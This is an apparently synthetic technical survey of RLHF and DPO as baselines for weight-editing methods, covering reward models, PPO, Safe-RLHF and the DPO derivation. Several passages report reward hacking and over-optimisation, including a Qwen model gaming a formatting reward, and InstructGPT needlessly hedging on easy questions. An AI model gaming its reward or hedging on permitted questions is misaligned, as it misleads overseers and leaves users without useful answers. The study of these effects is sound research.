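# Direct preference optimisation and RLHF as baselines for methods that edit model weights

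## Preference data, model weights and how the methods are judged

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are the two standard methods for training a language model on human preferences. Both start from records of which of two answers a person preferred. RLHF uses those records to train a second model that scores answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model. A newer family of methods edits a model by arithmetic on its weights. Researchers train one copy towards preferred answers and another towards dispreferred ones, subtract the second copy's weights from the first's, and add the difference to the weights of a starting model. RLHF and DPO are natural baselines for such an edit because they can use the same records.

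### Weights and supervised fine-tuning

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the function's parameters, or weights, which are usually billions of numbers. Xiao and Zhu (2026) write them as θ in *Foundations of Large Language Models*. Training changes the weights. Two models with the same architecture have the same number of weights, so anyone with both sets can subtract one from the other.

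Pre-training, the first and largest stage, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers usually address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with example responses and train the model to reproduce the responses token by token. The training objective is the same as in pre-training, except that developers leave out the prompt's tokens so the model learns to write answers and not questions. SFT is limited because it shows the model good responses without any worse ones to compare them with.

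### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred. For example, the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" might have response A, "Air scatters blue light more than red", and response B, "It reflects the sea". An annotator or another language model marks A as preferred. The label records which response was preferred, but not why. A is true and B is false, but A is also three words longer, so a model trained on many such pairs can learn to favour longer responses as well as true ones.

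To turn marks into something a computer can optimise, both RLHF and DPO rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every response a score r and sets the probability that A beats B to

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the sky answer A has score 2 and B has score 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because the probability depends only on the gap. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. A model that predicts such scores is called a reward model.

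Elo ratings, used in chess, apply the same formula on a different scale, where one unit of Bradley-Terry score is about 174 Elo points. The formula is an approximation, since it gives each response a single score and so cannot represent cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

### Policy, reference model and KL divergence

In preference training, the policy π is the model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x). The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, most often the SFT model, and developers measure the policy's drift against it.

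The measure of drift is the KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Suppose the two sky answers were the only possible ones, the reference model gave each a probability of 0.5, and training moved the policy to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The divergence is 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. Identical distributions give zero. Swapping the two models in the formula gives about 0.22, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. With the original order, the divergence grows fast when the policy gives substantial probability to text that the reference model considered very unlikely. Real models have far too many possible responses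 to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence by sampling from the policy.

### Task vectors and two kinds of edit

KL divergence describes how a model's outputs change, whereas weight editing starts from the change in its weights, θ. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) defined a task vector as a fine-tuned model's weights minus its weights before fine-tuning. Anyone can then multiply the vector by a scaling coefficient, α, and add it to the weights of a model with the same architecture.

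Write θ0 for the starting model, θ+ for the copy trained towards preferred outputs and θ− for the copy trained towards dispreferred ones. A one-sided edit uses one trained copy:

θ0 + α(θ+ − θ0).

A two-sided edit uses both:

θ0 + α(θ+ − θ−).

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, use the two-sided form, with η in place of α. To get θ− without new data, they swapped the labels in every preference pair and trained a second copy of the model on the result. In the sky example, "It reflects the sea" would become the preferred answer.

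A model with only two weights is enough to see the difference.

| Model | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model θ0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Copy trained towards preferred outputs θ+ | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Copy trained towards dispreferred outputs θ− | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| One-sided edit, α = 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| One-sided edit, α = 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Two-sided edit, α = 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The one-sided edit with α = 1 gives back θ+. With α = 2 it goes past θ+ in the same direction, to a model that nobody trained. In the two-sided edit the second weight stays at 2.0, because both copies had raised it by 0.2 and the subtraction cancels what they share. The main attraction of the two-sided form is that it should cancel changes that come from the prompts or the format of the data rather than from preference. Whether it does so in a model with billions of weights has to be tested. *Model Merging in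 the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that behaviour depends on weights in a highly nonlinear way, so sums of task vectors can have effects that a linear approximation would not predict.

In the table, the two-sided edit at α = 1 moves the model a straight-line distance of 0.60, while the one-sided edit moves it 0.45. If θ− had moved exactly opposite to θ+, the two-sided edit at α = 1 would be identical to the one-sided edit at α = 2. If a two-sided edit performs better at the same α, the longer step may therefore be the only reason.

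### Scores, judges and human votes

The cheapest way to compare two trained models is to score their answers with a reward model, then report average scores or a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which one model's answer scores higher. But reward models make many mistakes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over a hundred of them, mostly by having each pick the one correct response out of four. The best averaged 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on prompts with a precise instruction, such as a ban on the letter "u".

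Systematic errors in a reward model would matter more than random ones, because a policy trained against the reward model learns to produce whatever that model overrates. Lambert describes how the score usually keeps rising while the quality of the answers peaks and then falls. A score from the reward model used in training is therefore weak evidence of quality. A milder problem arises when the scorer and the trained model learned from the same preference pairs, since both may have picked up the same quirks. Liang and colleagues scored their edited models with reward models trained on the training split of their own preference dataset, though they also used GPT-4o as an outside judge.

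The second common way to evaluate these methods is to use a language model as a judge, and work on DPO most often uses AlpacaEval 2.0 for this. The tested model and a fixed baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo then reads both answers to each instruction and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means parity with the baseline.

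This win rate depends heavily on answer length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be concise, then to be as detailed as possible, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a regression similar to the Bradley-Terry formula, with three terms inside σ for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the same two prompts gave 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Among the top models, those that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers.

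According to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), the regression behind the corrected figure needs both long and short answers from a model, and can misjudge a model that only writes long ones. It also corrects only for length, so other biases remain. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted in markdown and the other in plain prose. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing markdown, four judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76. On a sample of only 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Judges also tend to favour their own outputs and text similar to their own, according to earlier work reviewed in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026). AlpacaEval uses the same model as judge and baseline, though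 Dubois and colleagues found that the ranking of five models stayed the same under three different judges.

Recent results seem to conflict on how much the order of the answers affects a judge's verdict. Soumik measured a position bias of at most 0.04 and calls it negligible. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare news summaries of equal length and found that swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Differences in set-up explain much of this conflict. Soumik's judges could declare a tie, and in his measure a preference for the first answer on some pairs offsets a preference for the second on others. Zarei and colleagues' judges had to choose between summaries that were near-paraphrases. When they were allowed a tie and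 asked to reason criterion by criterion, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. Order therefore matters most when two answers are close, as they will be when a new method has a small advantage over DPO. AlpacaEval randomises the order, which removes the bias on average but leaves the noise.

The other two instruments are meant to predict human rankings. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote, and the site converts the votes into Elo ratings. Dubois and colleagues treat it as a silver standard rather than a gold one because visitors may reward polish over facts they can't easily check. Live voting is also too expensive for the dozens of variants that a research project produces, so most comparisons of weight edits use reward models and judges.

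### What a fair baseline needs

No evaluation metric can make up for a weak baseline. RLHF, DPO and the weight-editing method should start from the same model and use the same preference pairs, or the result may reflect differences in the models or data rather than the methods. They should also be tuned with equal effort, which is harder to ensure.

DPO's results depend heavily on its settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO over a grid of learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and values of β, which governs how closely the policy stays to the reference model. For the model with 4 billion weights, the best combination beat the worst by about 295 Elo points, equivalent to an 84.5% chance of winning a comparison. DPO's whole gain over the SFT model was 176 points, equivalent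 to a 73.3% win rate, which is almost the same as for the one-unit gap in the sky example. The worst combinations fell below the SFT model, so a new method could beat DPO by a wide margin if DPO were run with one of them.

Settings borrowed from another recipe may not work well. The combination that did best with 1.7 billion weights was the worst of the nine shared combinations with 4 billion, and at the two largest sizes the best settings for one preference dataset were the worst for another. Each combination had only one training run, so some of this is chance, but the differences are too large to dismiss. Well-resourced developers routinely tune their settings. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a search over learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO. Performance fell once training went past an optimum that varied by task.

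Reported improvements can also disappear under careful controls. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran DPO and 19 published variants on one code base, with five runs each, and tested them on school mathematics problems. None beat plain DPO by a statistically significant margin. One variant, SimPO, ranked last among the preference methods at 1.5 billion weights and first at 7 billion. However, Li's main runs used the same learning rate across sizes, which does not ensure that every method was equally well tuned at each size. Given what Mahadik and colleagues found, the settings may explain part of SimPO's change in rank.

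Weight edits also add an imbalance to the comparison, because trying another α takes seconds of arithmetic plus an evaluation, while trying another learning rate for DPO takes a new training run. A researcher can easily test twenty values of α against one DPO configuration without noticing the imbalance. Choosing α on held-out prompts, as Ilharco and colleagues did, keeps the final test unbiased but does not make up for an untuned baseline. The two-sided edit also uses two training runs, so a DPO baseline should get two as well. The researcher can also use θ+ as a baseline without further training. If the edited model does not beat it, the subtraction has not helped.

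## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard example of RLHF is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe its three training stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a reward model trained on human rankings, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Earlier researchers had used human preferences to train simulated robots, Atari players and summarisers. InstructGPT extended the method to whatever customers asked for. OpenAI said it trained the first ChatGPT in the same way, with slight differences in data collection.

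### From rankings to a reward model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For 33,000 prompts, they also ranked between four and nine model responses from best to worst. Most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into a test page for earlier models.

Ranking is a cheap way to get preference pairs, because a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 of them: six for four responses, 36 for nine. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, though, and when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by putting all the pairs for a prompt into the same training step and averaging over them:

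loss = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) · E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ].

Here y_w is the preferred response in a pair, y_l is the dispreferred one, and E is the average over prompts, taken after summing over each prompt's pairs. The term inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the contractor's choice. In the sky example, scores of 2 for the preferred answer and 1 for the other give a loss of −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and training would raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other.

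The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of token probabilities. OpenAI used one with 6 billion weights for policies of every size, since training was less stable with 175 billion. It correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors who had supplied training data, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better on such data.

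### The penalised reward

In the third stage the policy writes responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No human labels anything at this point. To keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

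maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The coefficient β sets the price of drift. Since the KL divergence is an average of log-probability ratios, the training code can charge each response for its own ratio:

penalised reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Suppose a response scores 2.0 and its log-probability ratio is 2, which means the policy is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to write it as the reference model is. With β = 0.1, its penalised reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8. The optimiser would therefore favour a response that scores 1.9 and is equally likely under both models, because that response has no penalty. InstructGPT used a much smaller β of 0.02, which would raise the first response's penalised reward to 1.96 and make it the favoured one. In practice, the code applies the penalty token by token, which gives the same total because a response's log-probability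 is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

### PPO's clipped update

The policy receives a reward only after it has finished the response, so training has to estimate how much each token contributed. Another network, the value model, predicts the final reward from each point in the response. The advantage, A, is the reward that followed minus the value model's prediction. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

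Generating responses is slow, so developers want several updates from each batch. But after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch, and repeated steps on stale data can wreck it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removes the incentive to go too far. Let ρ be the probability the current policy gives a token divided by the probability it had when the policy wrote the batch. PPO maximises

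E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ],

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, the value InstructGPT used, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. For a good token with A = 1, the objective grows until ρ reaches 1.2 and then stays flat, so making the token still more likely earns nothing. For a bad token with A = −1 it goes flat once ρ falls below 0.8. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If that bad token's ρ has risen to 1.5, the formula takes −1.5 rather than the clipped −1.2, and the full pressure to correct the mistake remains.

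Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The objective averaged −0.39 without clipping, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.74 with the best-performing KL penalty in place of clipping. The networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so the exact figures are weak evidence about language models.

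InstructGPT's training combines clipping with a KL penalty. Clipping limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so the objective also needs the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the frozen reference model. Training uses four networks (policy, reference model, reward model and value model), and DPO is appealing largely because it needs fewer.

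### What InstructGPT achieved

Contractors compared InstructGPT's and GPT-3's answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. With both models at 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT on 85% (±3) of prompts, or 71% (±4) when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Those well-known figures include the gains from SFT as well as from RLHF. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the 175-billion-weight SFT model is a better measure of what the preference stage added. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences, but they came from the same suppliers as the first, and over 96% of the data was in English.

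InstructGPT's other gains were less consistent. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when told to be respectful, and it was no less biased.

PPO also made the models worse at some older tests of reading comprehension and translation, a decline the researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the updates reversed much of the decline, and the version they named InstructGPT includes this step. Raising β worked less well because it lowered the reward a lot, and scores on two reading tests never fully recovered. A comparison between RLHF and a weight edit therefore needs tests of general ability alongside preference scores, since either method could improve one while worsening the other.

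InstructGPT also hedged on easy questions. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told contractors to reward humility, which trained the reward model to give hedged answers higher scores.

### Reward over-optimisation

That is a mild case of over-optimisation, where the score rises but quality falls. Measuring it with people would take a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion weights on those labels. Finally, they ran PPO against a smaller model and tracked the gold model's score.

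The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, it followed

R(d) = d · (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. On this curve a moderate overshoot is cheap, since at twice the best KL divergence the policy still has about 92% of its peak gain. At 7.4 times the best divergence the gain is gone.

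Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. No simple formula captured the effect of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from that gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall even in DPO and related methods.

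Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so they warn against using KL divergence to compare how much two methods have optimised. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward. An edited model and a PPO model at the same KL divergence may therefore be at different points on their curves.

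The usual first remedy is the KL penalty, but in these experiments it only had the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty, though the researchers thought this might be sensitive to their settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports more favourable results for the penalty. Unconstrained reinforcement learning usually gave only a modest gain over SFT, and the penalty did better. Periodically replacing the reference model with a newer copy of the policy sometimes improved on the penalty's results. Penalising the size of the gradient worked best overall, except with the strongest reward model, where periodic replacement was slightly better.

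Developers can also work on the scorer. One approach trains several reward models and distrusts responses on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining scores are limits or approximations of one formula:

combined reward = −τ · log E[ e^(−r/τ) ],

where the average runs over the reward models' scores and τ sets the caution. If two models score a response 3 and 1, then τ = 1 gives 1.57, below the mean of 2. A very large τ gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. Disagreement can reveal only errors that the models do not share, however. Even ensembles whose members had separate pre-training still leave some reward hacking, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes from earlier work. Another option, listed in the survey of remedies in *UMM-RM* (2025),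 is to average the weights of several reward models into one, which is weight arithmetic applied to the scorer.

A more basic remedy is to collect new preference data. The reward model was trained on responses from an older policy, so its scores become less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one. Production teams therefore keep updating the preference data and the reward model, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process rather than a single pass.

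### How developers use it now

In early 2023, RLHF attracted most of the interest in post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training. Lambert now counts it as one of three parts of post-training. SFT teaches the format, preference training shapes style and qualities that are hard to define, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves skills such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. RLVR needs no reward model trained on preferences.

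Post-training has shifted from RLHF towards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). ZAYA1-8B, a model from May 2026, went through four stages of reinforcement learning. The first three used almost entirely verifiable tasks, and the last was a short RLHF phase for chat (*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, 2026). Mellum 2, from the same month, had no RLHF. Its developers used only prompts that allowed an automatic check, because they did not want noise from a reward model to swamp the training signal (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that teams often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work.

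Reward hacking can still occur without a reward model. In an experiment from the gradient-regularisation work, a small Qwen model trained on school mathematics optimised the part of its reward for correct formatting and got fewer answers right.

Recent recipes also divide training among several models. According to Lambert, the developers of several recent models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3, train around ten specialists and then train one final model to learn from all of them. Other developers merge the specialists' weights. An RLHF baseline with SFT, one reward model and PPO is therefore close to the 2022 recipe. It is still a sensible comparison for a weight edit that learns from the same preference pairs, but beating it would be little evidence of how the edit compares with a full 2026 pipeline.

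### Safe-RLHF

Liang and colleagues compare their two-sided edit with two variants of RLHF, both designed for conflicting goals. When someone asks for help with a crime, the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one, which makes a single preference label awkward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, against 61.7% when they gave one overall verdict.

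The helpfulness labels train an ordinary reward model, R. The safety labels train a cost model, C, which gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. Annotators also mark each response as safe or unsafe, and extra terms in the cost model's loss push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Zero thus has a meaning, which it lacks in a plain Bradley-Terry score, and the researchers can set a limit:

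maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −m,

where m sets how strict the limit is. To solve this they use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a price on harm that changes during training:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R(x, y)] + λ · (E[C(x, y)] + m).

PPO updates the policy's weights θ, and a separate step updates λ. λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once the policy complies. For example, if a harmful answer has reward 3 and cost 1, and a refusal has reward 0 and cost −2, then at λ = 0.5 the harmful answer scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the refusal scores 0 + 1 = 1. At λ = 4, they score −1 and 8. Because the limit applies to the average, many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones. Later variants, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reviews, replace this limit with stricter conditions.

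Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds. They collected new preference data in each round and, from the second round on, added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, equivalent to win rates of about 89% and 80%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

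The starting model was weak and the gains include three rounds of new data, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of the multiplier. Two narrower comparisons come closer to doing so. In the first, ordinary PPO using the first round's responses and single overall labels made the model much more helpful but improved its harmlessness far less. In the second, the researchers replaced λ with a fixed weight on cost and tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and the middle ones still fell short of Safe-RLHF in GPT-4 evaluations.

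### Rewarded soups

Safe-RLHF settles the balance during training. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) leave it until afterwards. They start from one model, run PPO separately for each reward, and average the resulting weights. For two rewards,

θ_soup = w·θ1 + (1 − w)·θ2,

where w is between 0 and 1 and anyone can change it without more training. The same model can be written as θ0 + w(θ1 − θ0) + (1 − w)(θ2 − θ0), so a rewarded soup is a sum of task vectors whose coefficients add up to 1. It has no copy trained towards dispreferred outputs and subtracts nothing, and it always lies between models that PPO has produced.

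For weight averaging to work, the model with averaged weights must score at least as high on each reward as the separate models do on average. Nothing guarantees this in a nonlinear network. Rame and colleagues prove it approximately for a simplified case and otherwise rely on experiments. They expect it to hold when the models share a pre-trained starting point and stay close to it.

The main language experiments used LLaMA-7B, already tuned to follow instructions. For summaries, one reward model judged completeness and the other factual accuracy. The rival method mixed the two rewards before training, with a new PPO run for every mixture. To compare the methods across the whole range of trade-offs, the researchers measured the area between each method's results and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The soups scored 0.367 on news articles, about 8% worse than the rival's 0.340, and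 1.176 on Reddit posts, about 1% better than the rival's 1.186. They came close to matching the rival with two training runs instead of many.

The scores come from the same reward models that PPO optimised, so they cannot show over-optimisation. Results outside language also varied. Soups beat the mixed reward in image generation, but in a simulated walking task a single run on an equal mixture did slightly better. In image captioning, averaging the two models' predictions worked better than averaging their weights, but it doubles the computation needed for each caption.

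## Direct preference optimisation

DPO starts from the same penalised objective as RLHF but samples no responses during training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) took a known formula for the best policy under any given reward and rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy. They then trained the policy on preference pairs with the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model.

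### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The RLHF objective is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit inside one average. Dividing by −β turns the problem into

minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ].

Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the first logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref in the denominator. The average now looks like a KL divergence between the policy and π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), except that these products do not add up to 1 over all responses. Their sum is

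Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

With this substitution, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose again that the two sky answers are the only possible ones, with reference probabilities of 0.5 each and rewards of 2 and 1. With β = 1, the best policy gives the first answer a probability of 0.73. With β = 0.1, drift is penalised much less and the probability rises above 0.9999.

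For a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. The way round this is to solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

In the sky example with β = 1, log Z(x) is 1.62. The two log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and adding 1.62 to each gives back the rewards of 2 and 1. Both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), so it cancels in the difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Putting the policy in training in place of π* and taking the negative logarithm, as for a reward model, gives the DPO loss:

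loss = −E[ log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ],

with y_w preferred and y_l dispreferred, as before. Each term of the form β · log(π/π_ref) is an implicit reward, and the difference between the two is the margin.

In principle, dropping Z(x) loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards differing only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. They also prove that exactly one reward in each family of such rewards has the implicit form, provided the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

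For each pair, DPO computes the log-probability of both responses under the policy and under the reference model, the only two networks it uses in training. The default settings in 2023 were β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with β = 0.5 for summarisation. The reference model should be the SFT model that wrote the pairs. When that model is unavailable, the recipe first fine-tunes another model on the preferred responses, so that the pairs resemble text the reference model might produce. Researchers have since adapted the loss to image models.

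### How the gradient weights hard pairs

The gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's weights is

−β · E[ σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ) ],

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Training steps go against the gradient, so they push the preferred response's log-probability up and the dispreferred one's down. The σ factor sets the strength of the push. It equals the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering of the pair.

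At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. A pair with a margin of 0.6 has a weight of 0.35, and one with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05. If the policy ranks a pair the wrong way round, with a margin of -0.6, the weight is 0.65. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Without this factor, the method raises one log-probability and lowers the other with the same weight for every pair. When Rafailov and colleagues tried that on summarisation, the model degenerated into repeating a single word. A drawback of the weighting is that it treats a mislabelled pair like a hard one, so the mislabelled pair keeps a high weight.

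### Why the preferred response can become less likely

The loss depends on the margin alone, and very different policies can share a margin. The table uses β = 0.1.

| Policy | Preferred log-ratio | Dispreferred log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Preferred response compared with the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | Equally likely |
| One rises, one falls | +2 | −4 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 7.4 times as likely |
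| Both fall | −3 | −9 | 0.6 | 0.44 | One twentieth as likely |

The loss improves by the same amount in the last two rows, but in the last row the policy has almost stopped producing the preferred response. A policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not depend on which responses receive it.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement. The loss falls during training, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To rule out complicated causes, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes"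 was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

Their explanation starts from the model's last layer, which holds a vector for every token. A token becomes more likely as the model's internal state moves towards its vector. DPO pushes the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes the large part of their meaning that the two vectors share, and what remains can point towards "Yes". For longer responses, the theory predicts more displacement when the model represents the two responses similarly.

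Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented the fall and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also links displacement to similar responses and finds it on both training and test prompts.

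In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the dispreferred response's influence on the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to either response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred one 0.1, lowering the dispreferred probability by 0.01 reduces the loss about four times as much as raising the preferred probability by 0.01. As the dispreferred probability approaches zero, the slope with respect to it grows without limit, so the loss can approach its minimum regardless of how the preferred probability changes. This argument is suggestive but not a proof, because training changes the probabilities only indirectly, through the weights.

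An experiment by Cho and colleagues agrees with this. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on 1% of UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, for 100 passes. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses both fell, the dispreferred one faster, and the total probability of the two responses also fell. They chose this extreme setting, with far more passes than normal, to make the dynamics visible.

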